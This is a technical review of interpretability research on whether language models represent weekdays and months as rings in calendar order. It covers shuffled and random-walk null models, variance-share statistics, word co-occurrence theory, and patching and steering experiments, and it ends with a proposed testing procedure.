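Gupta and colleagues applied their shortest-route test to a separate ring at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 2 to 28, and the route followed calendar order at all 27 layers. If every layer gets the same new labels, only one of the 360 distinct relabellings can put all of them in calendar order, so the layers don't count as independent successes and the p-value is still 1/360. Repeating the test in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL adds less evidence than it seems to, because all three models learned from text in which people use weekdays in much the same way.

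The angles between the days rule out an open arc, which their order alone can't do. Measured from the centre of the weekday plane, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, compared with 51 degrees in a regular heptagon. The plot of an open random walk would have a gap of about 129 degrees between Sunday and Monday. The weekday sequence has no such gap, so it returns to its start.

### Co-occurrence counts as a baseline

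The text that the models learned from also returns to its start. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* shows how this produces a ring in word vectors. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word i and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words i and j occur near each other. Algorithms such as word2vec approximately choose the vectors whose inner products best match

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

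which is positive when two words occur together more often than their frequencies would suggest.

Now suppose that how strongly two months attract each other depends only on the number of months h between them, counted the short way around the year. Then $M_{ij}=C(h)$, so the 12 × 12 table is circulant, like the one for a closed random walk, and its eigenvectors are waves. The eigenvalue of the wave with k cycles per year is

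$$\lambda_k=\sum_{j=0}^{11}M_{0j}\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}$$

A sine and a cosine of the same frequency share this eigenvalue. The vector for month n, written in its principal components, is therefore

$$w_n=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\left[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi n}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi n}{12},\dots\right]$$

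If C falls as months get further apart, $\lambda_1$ is usually the largest of these eigenvalues and the first two components form a ring. The derivation does not involve any calculation with dates.

In counts from Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially, both for months and for historical years. If C(h) falls as $\varphi^h$, and the count for two months includes every way around the year from one to the other, then $\lambda_k$ is proportional to the autoregressive surrogate's power at frequency k, from the formula given earlier with N = 12. As φ approaches 1, this becomes the spectrum of the closed random walk. Years don't wrap around, and the autoregressive surrogate gives years h apart a similarity of $\varphi^h$. Comparing the years with that surrogate therefore also compares them with what the word counts predict, provided φ matches the counts.

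### Years, months and the fit to real models

For an open sequence, the theory predicts that each component is a single wave rather than one of a pair, so any two components trace a Lissajous curve. The frequencies aren't whole numbers. When the similarity between years fades slowly, component 1 makes half a cycle over the full range of years, as in a random walk. When similarity falls to 37% of its starting value over half that range, component 1 satisfies tan k = −k, which gives k ≈ 2.03, or 0.65 of a cycle.

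The paper tests these predictions on word vectors from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. It estimates the parameters of C from the word counts and uses them to predict the shapes of the embeddings, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the embeddings. The relative sizes and frequencies of the components agree well with the predictions, but their absolute sizes usually don't, which the paper attributes to a simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues.

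Some results depart from the theory. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't follow the pattern of the others. Gemma tokenizes years one digit at a time, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations. An untrained network would also show this kind of similarity. "May" is out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the paper leaves it out when computing their principal components. Gemma's activations don't need this correction, since a prompt such as "The month of the year is May" makes the meaning clear. With such prompts, the months become more circular from layer to layer. The network therefore adds information that a table of word pairs can't contain, although this information brings the months closer to the ring that the other months' counts already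 predict.

To test this account, the paper removes the evidence that months occur near each other. It sets $M_{ij}$ to zero for every pair of months and computes new 1,000-dimensional word vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still form a ring in the right order, because their co-occurrence with seasonal words reflects their position in the year. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words are enough to restore the ring, but the months and the words "one" to "seventeen" are not.

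To see why, suppose each word i has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and occurs at time t with probability $P_i(1+g(t-t_i))$, where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\left[1+\frac1T\int g(u)\,g(u+t_i-t_j)\,du\right]$$

where T is the length of the year. The result depends only on the distance between $t_i$ and $t_j$, so all the seasonal words share one circulant table. Its leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the 144 deleted entries stay at 144, so with enough seasonal words the deletion hardly matters.

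Removing sentences that mention two months would therefore not be enough to produce a network without the month ring. Replacing each month name with a randomly chosen month, as resampling did with numbers, would also break the link between months and seasons. Without a network retrained on such text, the agreement between Gemma and the counts shows only that word statistics could produce Gemma's ring.

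### Why a network keeps the ring

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the ring without a neural network. They cut Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. PCA on the twelve columns of the resulting table that represent months arranged them in a circle.

They then trained an autoencoder to squeeze the 10,000 columns into 1,000 dimensions and rebuild them. Each word i has a direction $w_i$, and the network rebuilds its value $f_i$ as

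$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)f_j+b_i\Bigr)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Researchers usually treat the middle sum as interference that a network should keep small. But when "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, the contribution from one helps to rebuild the other, so the network does better if their directions are similar. The months end up on a ring again.

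The ring also depends on how much the network has to compress. In a small test, Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations and varied only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, the circle disappeared and each feature had its own perpendicular direction. The result with the deleted month counts fits this pattern. Word vectors with as many dimensions as words would have roughly reproduced the zeros, and the months' arrangement depended on the seasons only in the compressed vectors.

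Language models compress many tokens into far fewer dimensions. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions. Because of this compression, we would expect its representations of the months to form a ring even if it were never asked to do month arithmetic.

The rings in GPT-2-small, for example, did not come from successful arithmetic with dates. The model has both rings, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would give 7 and 12.

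### Interventions on the ring

Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues used both models in the patching experiment described at the start, where they moved a day or month to another point on its circle. To find the circle, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at the day or month named in the question. They made 294 of these moves for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how far each one shifted the model's output from the original answer toward the new one.

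These moves nearly matched replacing the whole layer and usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The second comparison is uneven because the circular intervention averaged out everything outside the circle, while the five-component replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day.

The fit to the circle also has a lot of freedom. If the top five components varied only with the day, the p/(N − 1) formula would give an average R² of 5/6, or 83%, for a circle with the days in scrambled order. The actual average is lower because some of the components also reflect the number of days to add.

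A scrambled circle might even pass the causal test. Suppose the seven days had unrelated vectors and a researcher fitted them to a circle in the wrong order. Moving the activation to Friday's point on this circle would produce a mixture of all seven vectors, with weights proportional to the cosines of their angles from Friday. Friday would have weight 1, its two neighbours 0.62, and the rest negative weights. The mixture would resemble Friday more than any other day, so the model would probably answer as if Friday had been the day in the question. The interventions therefore show that the plane encodes which day it is. To show that the calendar order matters, they would have to work better than the same interventions on scrambled circles.

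Another experiment by Engels and colleagues leaves less room for this. Their clustering had found a weekday plane in layer 8 of Mistral without using the date questions, and they fitted the circle inside that plane. Two dimensions can explain only a third of a scrambled circle on average. The intervention still worked, with an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted to the questions (more negative is better). When they applied both layer 8 circles to layer 6, the circle from the clustering scored −2.32 and the circle fitted to the questions scored 0.03, or no effect. The plane from the clustering is thus a stable part of how Mistral represents weekdays, and the model's answers depend on it.

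### Adding months without a period of twelve

That dependence doesn't mean that Mistral or Llama adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues located the addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Their method searches for a small subspace where swapping activations between two questions changes the answer as predicted. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% success. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer.

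A circle of twelve months can't explain what the layer represents at that point. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the result from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, sums of 3 and 15 made the model output different numbers, although both mean March and are the same point on a circle with a period of 12. The model's mistakes also count against rotation. It answered 82% of month questions correctly when the number of months to add was at most twelve, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. Rotating past December should be no harder than rotating between any other months, but converting a sum such as 14 into February takes an extra step that is needed only for sums above twelve.

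The addition depends mainly on the 28 neurons mentioned earlier, about 0.2% of that MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the layer cut it only to 86%. One of the 28 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, which are ten hours apart, even though the question uses a 24-hour clock.

Feucht and colleagues also fitted circles for the months, weekdays and hours themselves. They found these circles throughout the network at the word that names the starting point, but found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is weaker evidence than the transplants because they searched only the top five principal components, and a circle can exist without appearing in the leading components. In Mistral, for example, Engels and colleagues could see a circle for the answer at layer 25 only after subtracting everything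 that the starting day and the number of days explained separately. The transplants don't have this weakness, but they cover one model and only questions that count forwards.

### Smooth steering near the output

If the ring isn't where the addition happens, it might still be a continuous scale on which positions between two days mean something. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give the best evidence for this. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 for each answer to a weekday question and joined the seven averages with a smooth closed curve. Moving the activation along this curve shifted the output steadily through neighbouring days. Moving it in a straight line instead made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the path, unrelated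 words sometimes got more probability than any day.

Part of this result follows from how the curve is constructed. A curve from Tuesday to Friday in calendar order passes exactly through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so the output should move through those days in that order whatever the vectors are. A straight line between two unrelated vectors would also jump directly from one day to the other. The construction doesn't guarantee a smooth change between one average and the next.

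Their measure of agreement between the two curves has the same problem. They report a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. Seven unrelated vectors are about equally far apart, so a curve through them in calendar order has seven roughly equal steps, and distance along it is roughly proportional to the number of days. If the output curve also has roughly equal steps, the correlation is close to 1 even if the activations contain no ring.

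The straight-line distances are a better test because they don't depend on the order used to join the points. The next table compares the reported correlations with those that two artificial arrangements would give if the output curve had equal steps.

| Distances between activations | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Straight line, regular polygon | 0.99 | 0.97 |
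| Straight line, unrelated vectors | About 0 | About 0 |

Wurgaft and colleagues present the lower straight-line correlations as a reason to prefer the curve. These correlations are also the figures that distinguish real calendar structure from an arbitrary curve. By this measure, the structure is strong for weekdays but much weaker for months at this layer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations whose outputs follow the output curve. The resulting path bent in the same way as the activation curve. This similarity is harder to attribute to how the experiment was constructed, because they didn't impose the activation curve on the search.

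Gupta and colleagues point out that layer 28 is close to the output of a 32-layer network, so a gradual change in the activation there passes almost directly into a gradual change in the probabilities. They repeated the experiment with the same questions but moved the activation at layer 2, at the word that names the starting day. The output then changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly in between.

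Gupta and colleagues measured this as sensitivity, the amount by which a small push at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. For pushes along the ring, sensitivity was 3.7 times as high between the days as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For pushes in a random direction outside the ring, the ratios were only 1.09, 1.25 and 1.00. Some of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, but a weaker version remained after they removed those scores. They caution that researchers don't fully understand why networks have such insensitive regions, so the steps alone don't prove that the days are separate states.

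### Time of day and unrelated modifiers

If positions between the days mean anything, the most natural meaning is the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral "very early on Monday" moved Monday towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama with clock times, in sentences such as "It was 7 pm on Monday", and the largest shift they measured was 6.3 degrees. If the ring were a weekly clock with noon at the centre of each day, midnight would be half a step, or about 26 degrees, away from the centre.

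Any extra words in the sentence change the activation, and some of that change falls in the weekday plane, so zero degrees is also the wrong baseline. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried two-token modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty". These moved the days by amounts similar to those for clock times, so a movement of a few degrees can be explained without the time of day. The clock times did have a consistent direction, with early hours moving the days toward the previous day and late hours toward the next, so the plane may contain some information about the time.

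Gupta and colleagues also report that the main direction for clock time makes an angle of 88 degrees with the weekday plane. This is close to the angle expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed plane is 2/4096, which corresponds to about 88.7 degrees. The angle is therefore little evidence of a learned separation between day and hour, but it does show that most of the information about the hour lies off the ring.

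In the decisive test, which was causal, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted next. From 32 candidate openings they kept the twelve whose predictions weren't concentrated on a single hour, which left room for the average to change. They then shifted the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and compared the effect with that of two other shifts of the same length.

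| Direction of the push | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
| From "early" to "late", outside the ring | 1.1 hours later |
| From "late" to "early", outside the ring | 1.8 hours earlier |

On a weekly clock, halfway to the next day is twelve hours, but the push along the ring changed the prediction by only about a minute. The comparison with a random direction would be weak evidence on its own, because both pushes might have been too small to affect anything. However, pushes of the same length between "early" and "late" changed the prediction by more than an hour, which rules out that explanation.

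The space between two days could also represent uncertainty between them. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference for one day over the other. As the preference weakened, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. With no preference, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations overlapped too much to separate, so this result comes mainly from days two or three apart.

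In about 33,000 web page excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were spread over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, so most of it had come from the preceding words, which move all seven days together. Without this matched control, a plot would have suggested a continuous ring with no gaps between the days.

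The seven days lie in a closed circle in calendar order, and the circle matches the way people use the words. Gupta and colleagues object to treating the curve between the days as part of the representation, but they write that their results "do not imply that the circular weekday geometry is spurious or meaningless".

The result may not extend to months. Few concepts fall between one weekday and the next, but the year has seasons, holidays and weather, and the theory based on word counts gives words for these their own positions. Engels and colleagues found that "winter" falls between December and January in Mistral's month ring. Gupta and colleagues' steering test would suit months well. If a push from December towards January made a model more likely to mention winter, and random pushes of the same length did not, points between those two months would have a meaning that points between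 Monday and Tuesday seem to lack.

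## How much variance a circle must explain

The weekday ring passed tests of order and closure, which don't measure how much variance it explains. The cases so far differ mainly in which explanations researchers have ruled out. Finding that a ring explained 70% of the variance instead of 25% would not have ruled out most of the explanations that remain.

| Case | Claim | Comparisons made | Comparison missing | Still open |
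|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic nuclei | Number embeddings form a helix | Networks trained on other properties; changes to the helix's shape | Surrogates as smooth as the embeddings | A smooth arc plus a real even-odd split |
| Motor cortex | Activity rotates during a reach | Simulated neurons, shuffles and, later, surrogates matched for smoothness | Surrogates that include feedback from the body | Whether the cortex generates the rotation alone |
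| Entorhinal cortex | Activity repeatedly circles a ring | Shifted and scrambled cells; two other brain areas | The highest peak in each shuffle, for single cells | How many single cells oscillate |
| Addition modulo 113 | A few circles do the addition | Random embeddings, removal of frequencies, a network that only memorized | A rival formula for the logits, which came later | How the network combines the circles |
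| Number tokens | Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 serve arithmetic | Token counts; resampled text | Text with equal counts but ordinary contexts | Whether contexts alone also cause spikes |
| GPT-J | The model adds with a helix | Reordered numbers, a polynomial, principal components | Scrambled last digits | Ten separate digit vectors and a smooth bend |
| Weekdays and months | A ring in calendar order | Shortest routes, word counts, random pushes | Scrambled circles; a network retrained on altered text | Whether word statistics explain the whole ring |

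### Expected shares for short sequences

The share of variance in the top two components depends on the number of items and how smooth the sequence is. For N unrelated vectors in very many dimensions, all N − 1 components have nearly equal variance, so the top two hold about 2/(N − 1) of the total. For the random walks described earlier, each component's share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

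If each step has an expected squared length of 1, two items h places apart have an expected squared distance of h in an open walk and h(N − h)/N in a closed one. Adding up these distances over all pairs and dividing by N gives the total squared distance from the average, which is (N² − 1)/6 for the open walk and (N² − 1)/12 for the closed one. The top two components therefore hold

$$\text{closed: }\frac{6}{(N^2-1)\sin^2(\pi/N)}\qquad\text{open: }\frac{3}{2(N^2-1)}\left[\frac{1}{\sin^2(\pi/2N)}+\frac{1}{\sin^2(\pi/N)}\right]$$

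| Number of items | Random vectors | Closed random walk | Open random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33% | 66% | 80% |
| 12 | 18% | 63% | 77% |
| 100 | 2% | 61% | 76% |

No fixed percentage of variance separates rings from other arrangements. A 50% threshold would exclude the random vectors but accept both walks. A 70% threshold would accept the open walk, which has no cycle, and reject the closed walk, which has one. A ring that explains 20% of the variance among 100 items would fail both thresholds, even though that is ten times the share expected from random vectors.

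Each component's share of the variance has to be calculated using the total variance after centring. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for walks of finite length divides by N(N + 1)/2, the total before centring. For seven items, this would put the combined share of components 1 and 2 at 23% instead of 80%. Their figures for long walks are unaffected because they rescale the shares to add up to one.

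### The sizes of the two components

An open walk has a larger top-two share than a closed one, but it divides that share unequally. The ratio of its first component to its second is

$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi/N)}{\sin^2(\pi/2N)}=4\cos^2\frac{\pi}{2N}$$

which is 3.8 for seven items, 3.9 for twelve and 4.0 for a hundred. A circle and a closed walk both have an expected ratio of 1.

Measured ratios are always somewhat above 1 because PCA puts the larger component first. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw this effect in sequences with almost no memory, whose components should have had equal variance but declined from first to last. The effect is stronger when the vectors vary in fewer directions. For seven items varying in 40 equally strong directions, a closed walk typically has a ratio of about 1.5, while an open walk usually has a ratio between about 2 and 7. A ratio of 1.2 is therefore strong evidence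 against an open walk, but a ratio of 2 doesn't settle whether the walk is open or closed.

In Gupta and colleagues' clock-time prompts, such as "It was 7 pm on Monday", the two components that contained the weekday ring held 13.5% and 11.5% of the variance, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio is informative only together with the components' share of the variance and the order of the items around the ring, since unrelated vectors also have components of similar size.

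### A weekday example with a 70% share

As an invented example, suppose a researcher averages a model's activations for each day of the week and finds six components that explain 40%, 30%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of the variance between the averages. The first pair of components traces one cycle per week, the second pair traces two cycles, and the third pair traces three. Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 therefore account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance. The distance between the Sunday and Monday averages is about the same as between other consecutive days.

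Shuffling the labels can't test the share of the top two components, because PCA doesn't use the labels and the share would be 70% every time. The share at frequency 1 changes with the order and averages 33% over all orders. No other cyclic order can reach 70%. A frequency consists of two patterns across the items, a cosine and a sine, and the top two components hold the most variance that any two patterns can. The real order is therefore the best of 360, and p = 1/360.

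Random vectors also average 33% at frequency 1. An untrained network should too, because each of the seven names is a single token in the three models Gupta and colleagues studied, so the names start as unrelated vectors.

An autoregressive surrogate sets a higher baseline. In the example, the mean squared distance between neighbours is 0.60 times the mean over all pairs. A surrogate with φ = 0.59 matches this ratio and has an expected share of 59% at frequency 1. The observed 70% is higher than this, but only slightly higher than the 66% expected from a closed random walk.

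| Comparison | Average share at frequency 1 | How often it reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | 33% | Only in the real order, 1 in 360 |
| Random vectors | 33% | Almost never |
| Autoregressive surrogate, φ = 0.59 | 59% | About 1% |
| Closed random walk | 66% | About 19% |

The invented ring is therefore in calendar order and closes more tightly than an open sequence of the same smoothness usually would, but it isn't unusually round for a closed sequence. The component ratio of 4 to 3 makes an open random walk without matched smoothness an unlikely explanation, although such a walk would also average 66% at frequency 1.

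### Why the number of dimensions changes the verdict

The percentages in the last column assume that the vectors vary in a limited number of directions. In the example, the effective dimension, defined earlier as the number of equally strong components with the same spread, is 3.6. A closed walk through seven items has an effective dimension of about

$$\frac{D+0.5}{0.25D+1.25}$$

when its steps have D equally strong directions. This approaches 4 as D grows and equals 3.6 at D = 40. The autoregressive surrogate needs about the same D, while unrelated vectors need only about 10.

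The spread of the null also depends on D. In each direction, the power at frequency 1 is a sum of two squared normal variables with equal variance. Adding up D directions gives a total whose variance, relative to its squared mean, is 1/D. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the expected shares of a closed walk at the three frequencies (0.664, 0.205 and 0.131). The standard deviation of the share at frequency 1 is then approximately

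$$w_1\sqrt{\frac{(1-w_1)^2+w_2^2+w_3^2}{D}}=\frac{0.275}{\sqrt D}$$

| Directions D | Standard deviation | Chance that a closed walk reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.4 points | Practically zero |
| 500 | 1.2 points | 0.1% |
| 40 | 4.4 points | 19% |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 32% |

The average is about 66% in every row, but a value of 70% is overwhelming evidence against a closed walk in the first row and no evidence in the last. A researcher who generated surrogates in all 4,096 of the model's dimensions would therefore report a highly significant result from the same seven vectors. The formula is only a guide, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Judging significance requires simulated surrogates that match the data's effective dimension.

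Fewer directions also raise the top two components' share of the variance, even for unrelated vectors, because PCA picks the two components that happen to be largest. For unrelated vectors in 33 directions, about the number that matches real weekday vectors, random matrix theory predicts that the top two components explain about half the variance. The share at frequency 1 still averages a third because its two patterns are fixed in advance, so it is the safer statistic when the item order is known.

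### Which variance to divide by

A percentage also depends on which variance the researcher divides by. The percentages so far divide by the variance between item averages. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) instead divides by the total variance across a set of inputs, and defines a feature's share as the R² of a regression that predicts the representation from the feature's value. That total includes variance from everything else that differs between prompts. If the variance within each weekday is three times the variance between weekdays, a ring that explains 70% of the variance between weekdays explains 17.5% of the total.

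In Gupta and colleagues' clock-time data, the plane of the ring held 25% of all variance, and almost all of the variance in that plane was between weekdays. They don't report the total variance between weekdays across all components, but from their other figures, the plane could hold anywhere from about 30% to nearly all of it.

The same choice affects claims about how tightly activations cluster around each day. In Gupta and colleagues' web text, the spread within a day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, or 0.23 without the effect of the preceding words. If the radius is 1, the variance between days in the ring's plane is about 1, so the day accounts for 1/(1 + 0.65²), or 70%, of the variance in that plane with the effect of the preceding words included, and 95% without it.

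A claim about how the items are arranged should naturally use the variance between item averages as its denominator. Total variance is better for a claim about how much of the model's activity the ring accounts for, as long as the researcher describes the prompts, since a more varied set would lower the figure. Either denominator can support a test if the null uses the same one. Switching to total variance multiplies the ring's share and the shuffled average by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

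Removing a component also raises the share of variance that the remaining components explain. Engels and colleagues left the intensity component out of their plots of the rings, although they described the full shape as perhaps closer to a cone. Leaving out such a component can be reasonable, but it makes a smooth sequence look more circular. In an open walk through seven items, the first three components hold 63.1%, 16.6% and 8.0% of the variance. Components 2 and 3 so hold 25% of the total but 67% of what remains without component 1, about the same share as the top two components hold in a closed walk.

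Each surrogate's first component must therefore be removed too. Averaging the activations for each item first may make this unnecessary, because it removes most of the variation in intensity that occurs between prompts but not between days.

Regression can remove more than one component. Engels and colleagues regressed attention heads' outputs on the starting day and the number of days to add, then included the answer as well. For one head in layer 28, this raised R² from 0.39 to 0.73, so the answer explained another 34% of the total variance, or 56% of what the two inputs had left unexplained. The baseline for the 56% figure is 17%, because the 49 questions leave 36 independent patterns after the regression on both inputs, and the answer accounts for six of them.

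### A testing procedure

Before looking at any plots, the researcher should write down the items, their order, the frequency, the layer, the token position, the denominator and any component to leave out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. A ring noticed while browsing plots is a good reason to run the test, but the test then needs new data.

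The next step is to split the prompts into two sets, A and B. A researcher who uses the data to choose a plane should do so on A and measure the plane's share of the variance on B. This keeps noise in A from inflating the measured share, but, as explained earlier, it doesn't test for circularity. Gupta and colleagues did this for web text, fitting the plane on 16,879 excerpts and analysing 32,799 from other documents.

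Noise also distorts a share at a fixed frequency. It spreads evenly over the frequencies and pulls every share towards the shuffled average. If noise adds a quarter as much variance as the real differences between days, a true share of 80% appears as (0.80 + 0.25/3)/1.25, or 71%. Two sets of prompts allow an estimate without this bias:

$$P_k^{AB}=\operatorname{Re}\sum_{j=1}^{d}F_k^{(j)}(A)\,\overline{F_k^{(j)}(B)}$$

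The noise in A is independent of the noise in B, so it contributes zero on average. The estimate can be unstable with few prompts. The surrogates should go through the same calculation with similar noise.

The researcher can then run the nulls in order of strictness: shuffled labels, the untrained network, open surrogates matched for smoothness, and closed loops. Counts from the training text come last because they address where the ring came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists variations that take less compute, such as randomizing only some of a network's layers. If trained embeddings followed by random layers still produce the ring, the layers didn't need training to create it. The paper also suggests random rotations of the activations, but these are useless here because a rotation preserves all distances and variance shares.

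A search requires more surrogates than a single test, unless the test statistic is the best score over the whole search. Twenty surrogates are enough for one test at the 0.05 level, but a Bonferroni correction for 27 layers requires at least 539.

Someone screening thousands of clusters might tolerate a few false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among accepted results. Its claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" is slightly too strong, because the guarantee covers the average over repeated studies, not any particular list.

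Even this criterion is hard to meet for groups of seven, such as the weekdays. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, a standard way to control the false discovery rate, compares the kth smallest p-value with k times the target rate divided by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups and a target of 10%, a group with a p-value of 1/360 can pass only if at least 28 groups, including itself, have p-values that low. About 2.8 groups would have p-values that low by chance.

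A report should give the circle's share of the variance alongside the range expected under the null model. For the invented example, it might read: "Frequency 1 accounted for 70% of the variance between weekday averages. For closed random walks with the same effective dimension, the middle 95% of shares fell between 57% and 74%. Shuffled orders averaged 33%." Readers can then see that the ring passes the comparison with shuffled orders but not the one with random walks. The uncertainty in the 70% also matters, and researchers can estimate it by resampling the prompts in the saved activations, without running the model again.

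### Is a closed loop already a circle?

A proponent of the weekday ring could object that the closed random walk is an unfair null because it visits the days in order and returns to its start. That is what most people mean by saying the days lie on a circle, so failing to beat this null would not show that the ring is absent.

This objection is right about the claim of cyclic order, but the closed walk tests a narrower claim, that one frequency dominates more than it would in a smooth, closed sequence. Seven items are barely enough to test even that. In a closed sequence, the neighbour ratio is a weighted sum of the shares at the three frequencies. The example's ratio of 0.60 restricts the share at frequency 1 to between 62% and 79%, whatever produced the sequence. A closed surrogate with exactly the same smoothness would therefore reproduce most of the result.

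The narrower claim still matters when a researcher wants to replace the activations with points on a perfect circle, or argues that a network computes by rotating a single circle. It also matters for explaining where the ring comes from. The theory based on word counts predicts a spectrum that approaches the closed walk's when similarity between the items fades slowly, so a ring no rounder than that is no reason to look beyond the text for a cause. The test has much more power with a hundred items or more, because a spike at period 10 stands out against smooth, closed surrogates with no preferred period.

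### Circles with little variance

A circle can also be important to a model's computation while explaining little variance. *Representation biases* (2025) trained a small network to classify two features of its input, one easy and one hard. Although the two features had similar roles in the task, the first several components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little organization for the hard one. A researcher looking only at those components could have concluded that the network barely represented the hard feature.

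In the earlier cases, neither the variance a structure explained nor how clearly it appeared was a reliable guide to its role in computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix affected GPT-J's addition more than principal components that explained more variance, and GPT-2 has clear rings but can't do the date arithmetic.

An intervention is therefore better evidence that a model uses a circle than any variance share, but interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Removing a circle that the model normally uses may then change nothing, because another pathway compensates. Patching can also make an unused circle look important by activating a pathway that the model wouldn't otherwise have used.

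To claim that a model uses the circular arrangement, a researcher also needs to repeat the intervention with scrambled circles, as with the weekdays, and with random planes that hold the same variance. The random planes are especially useful for a small circle. If removing 2% of the variance in the circle's plane makes the model's answers wrong and removing 2% elsewhere has no effect, the plane matters to the task even though it holds little variance.
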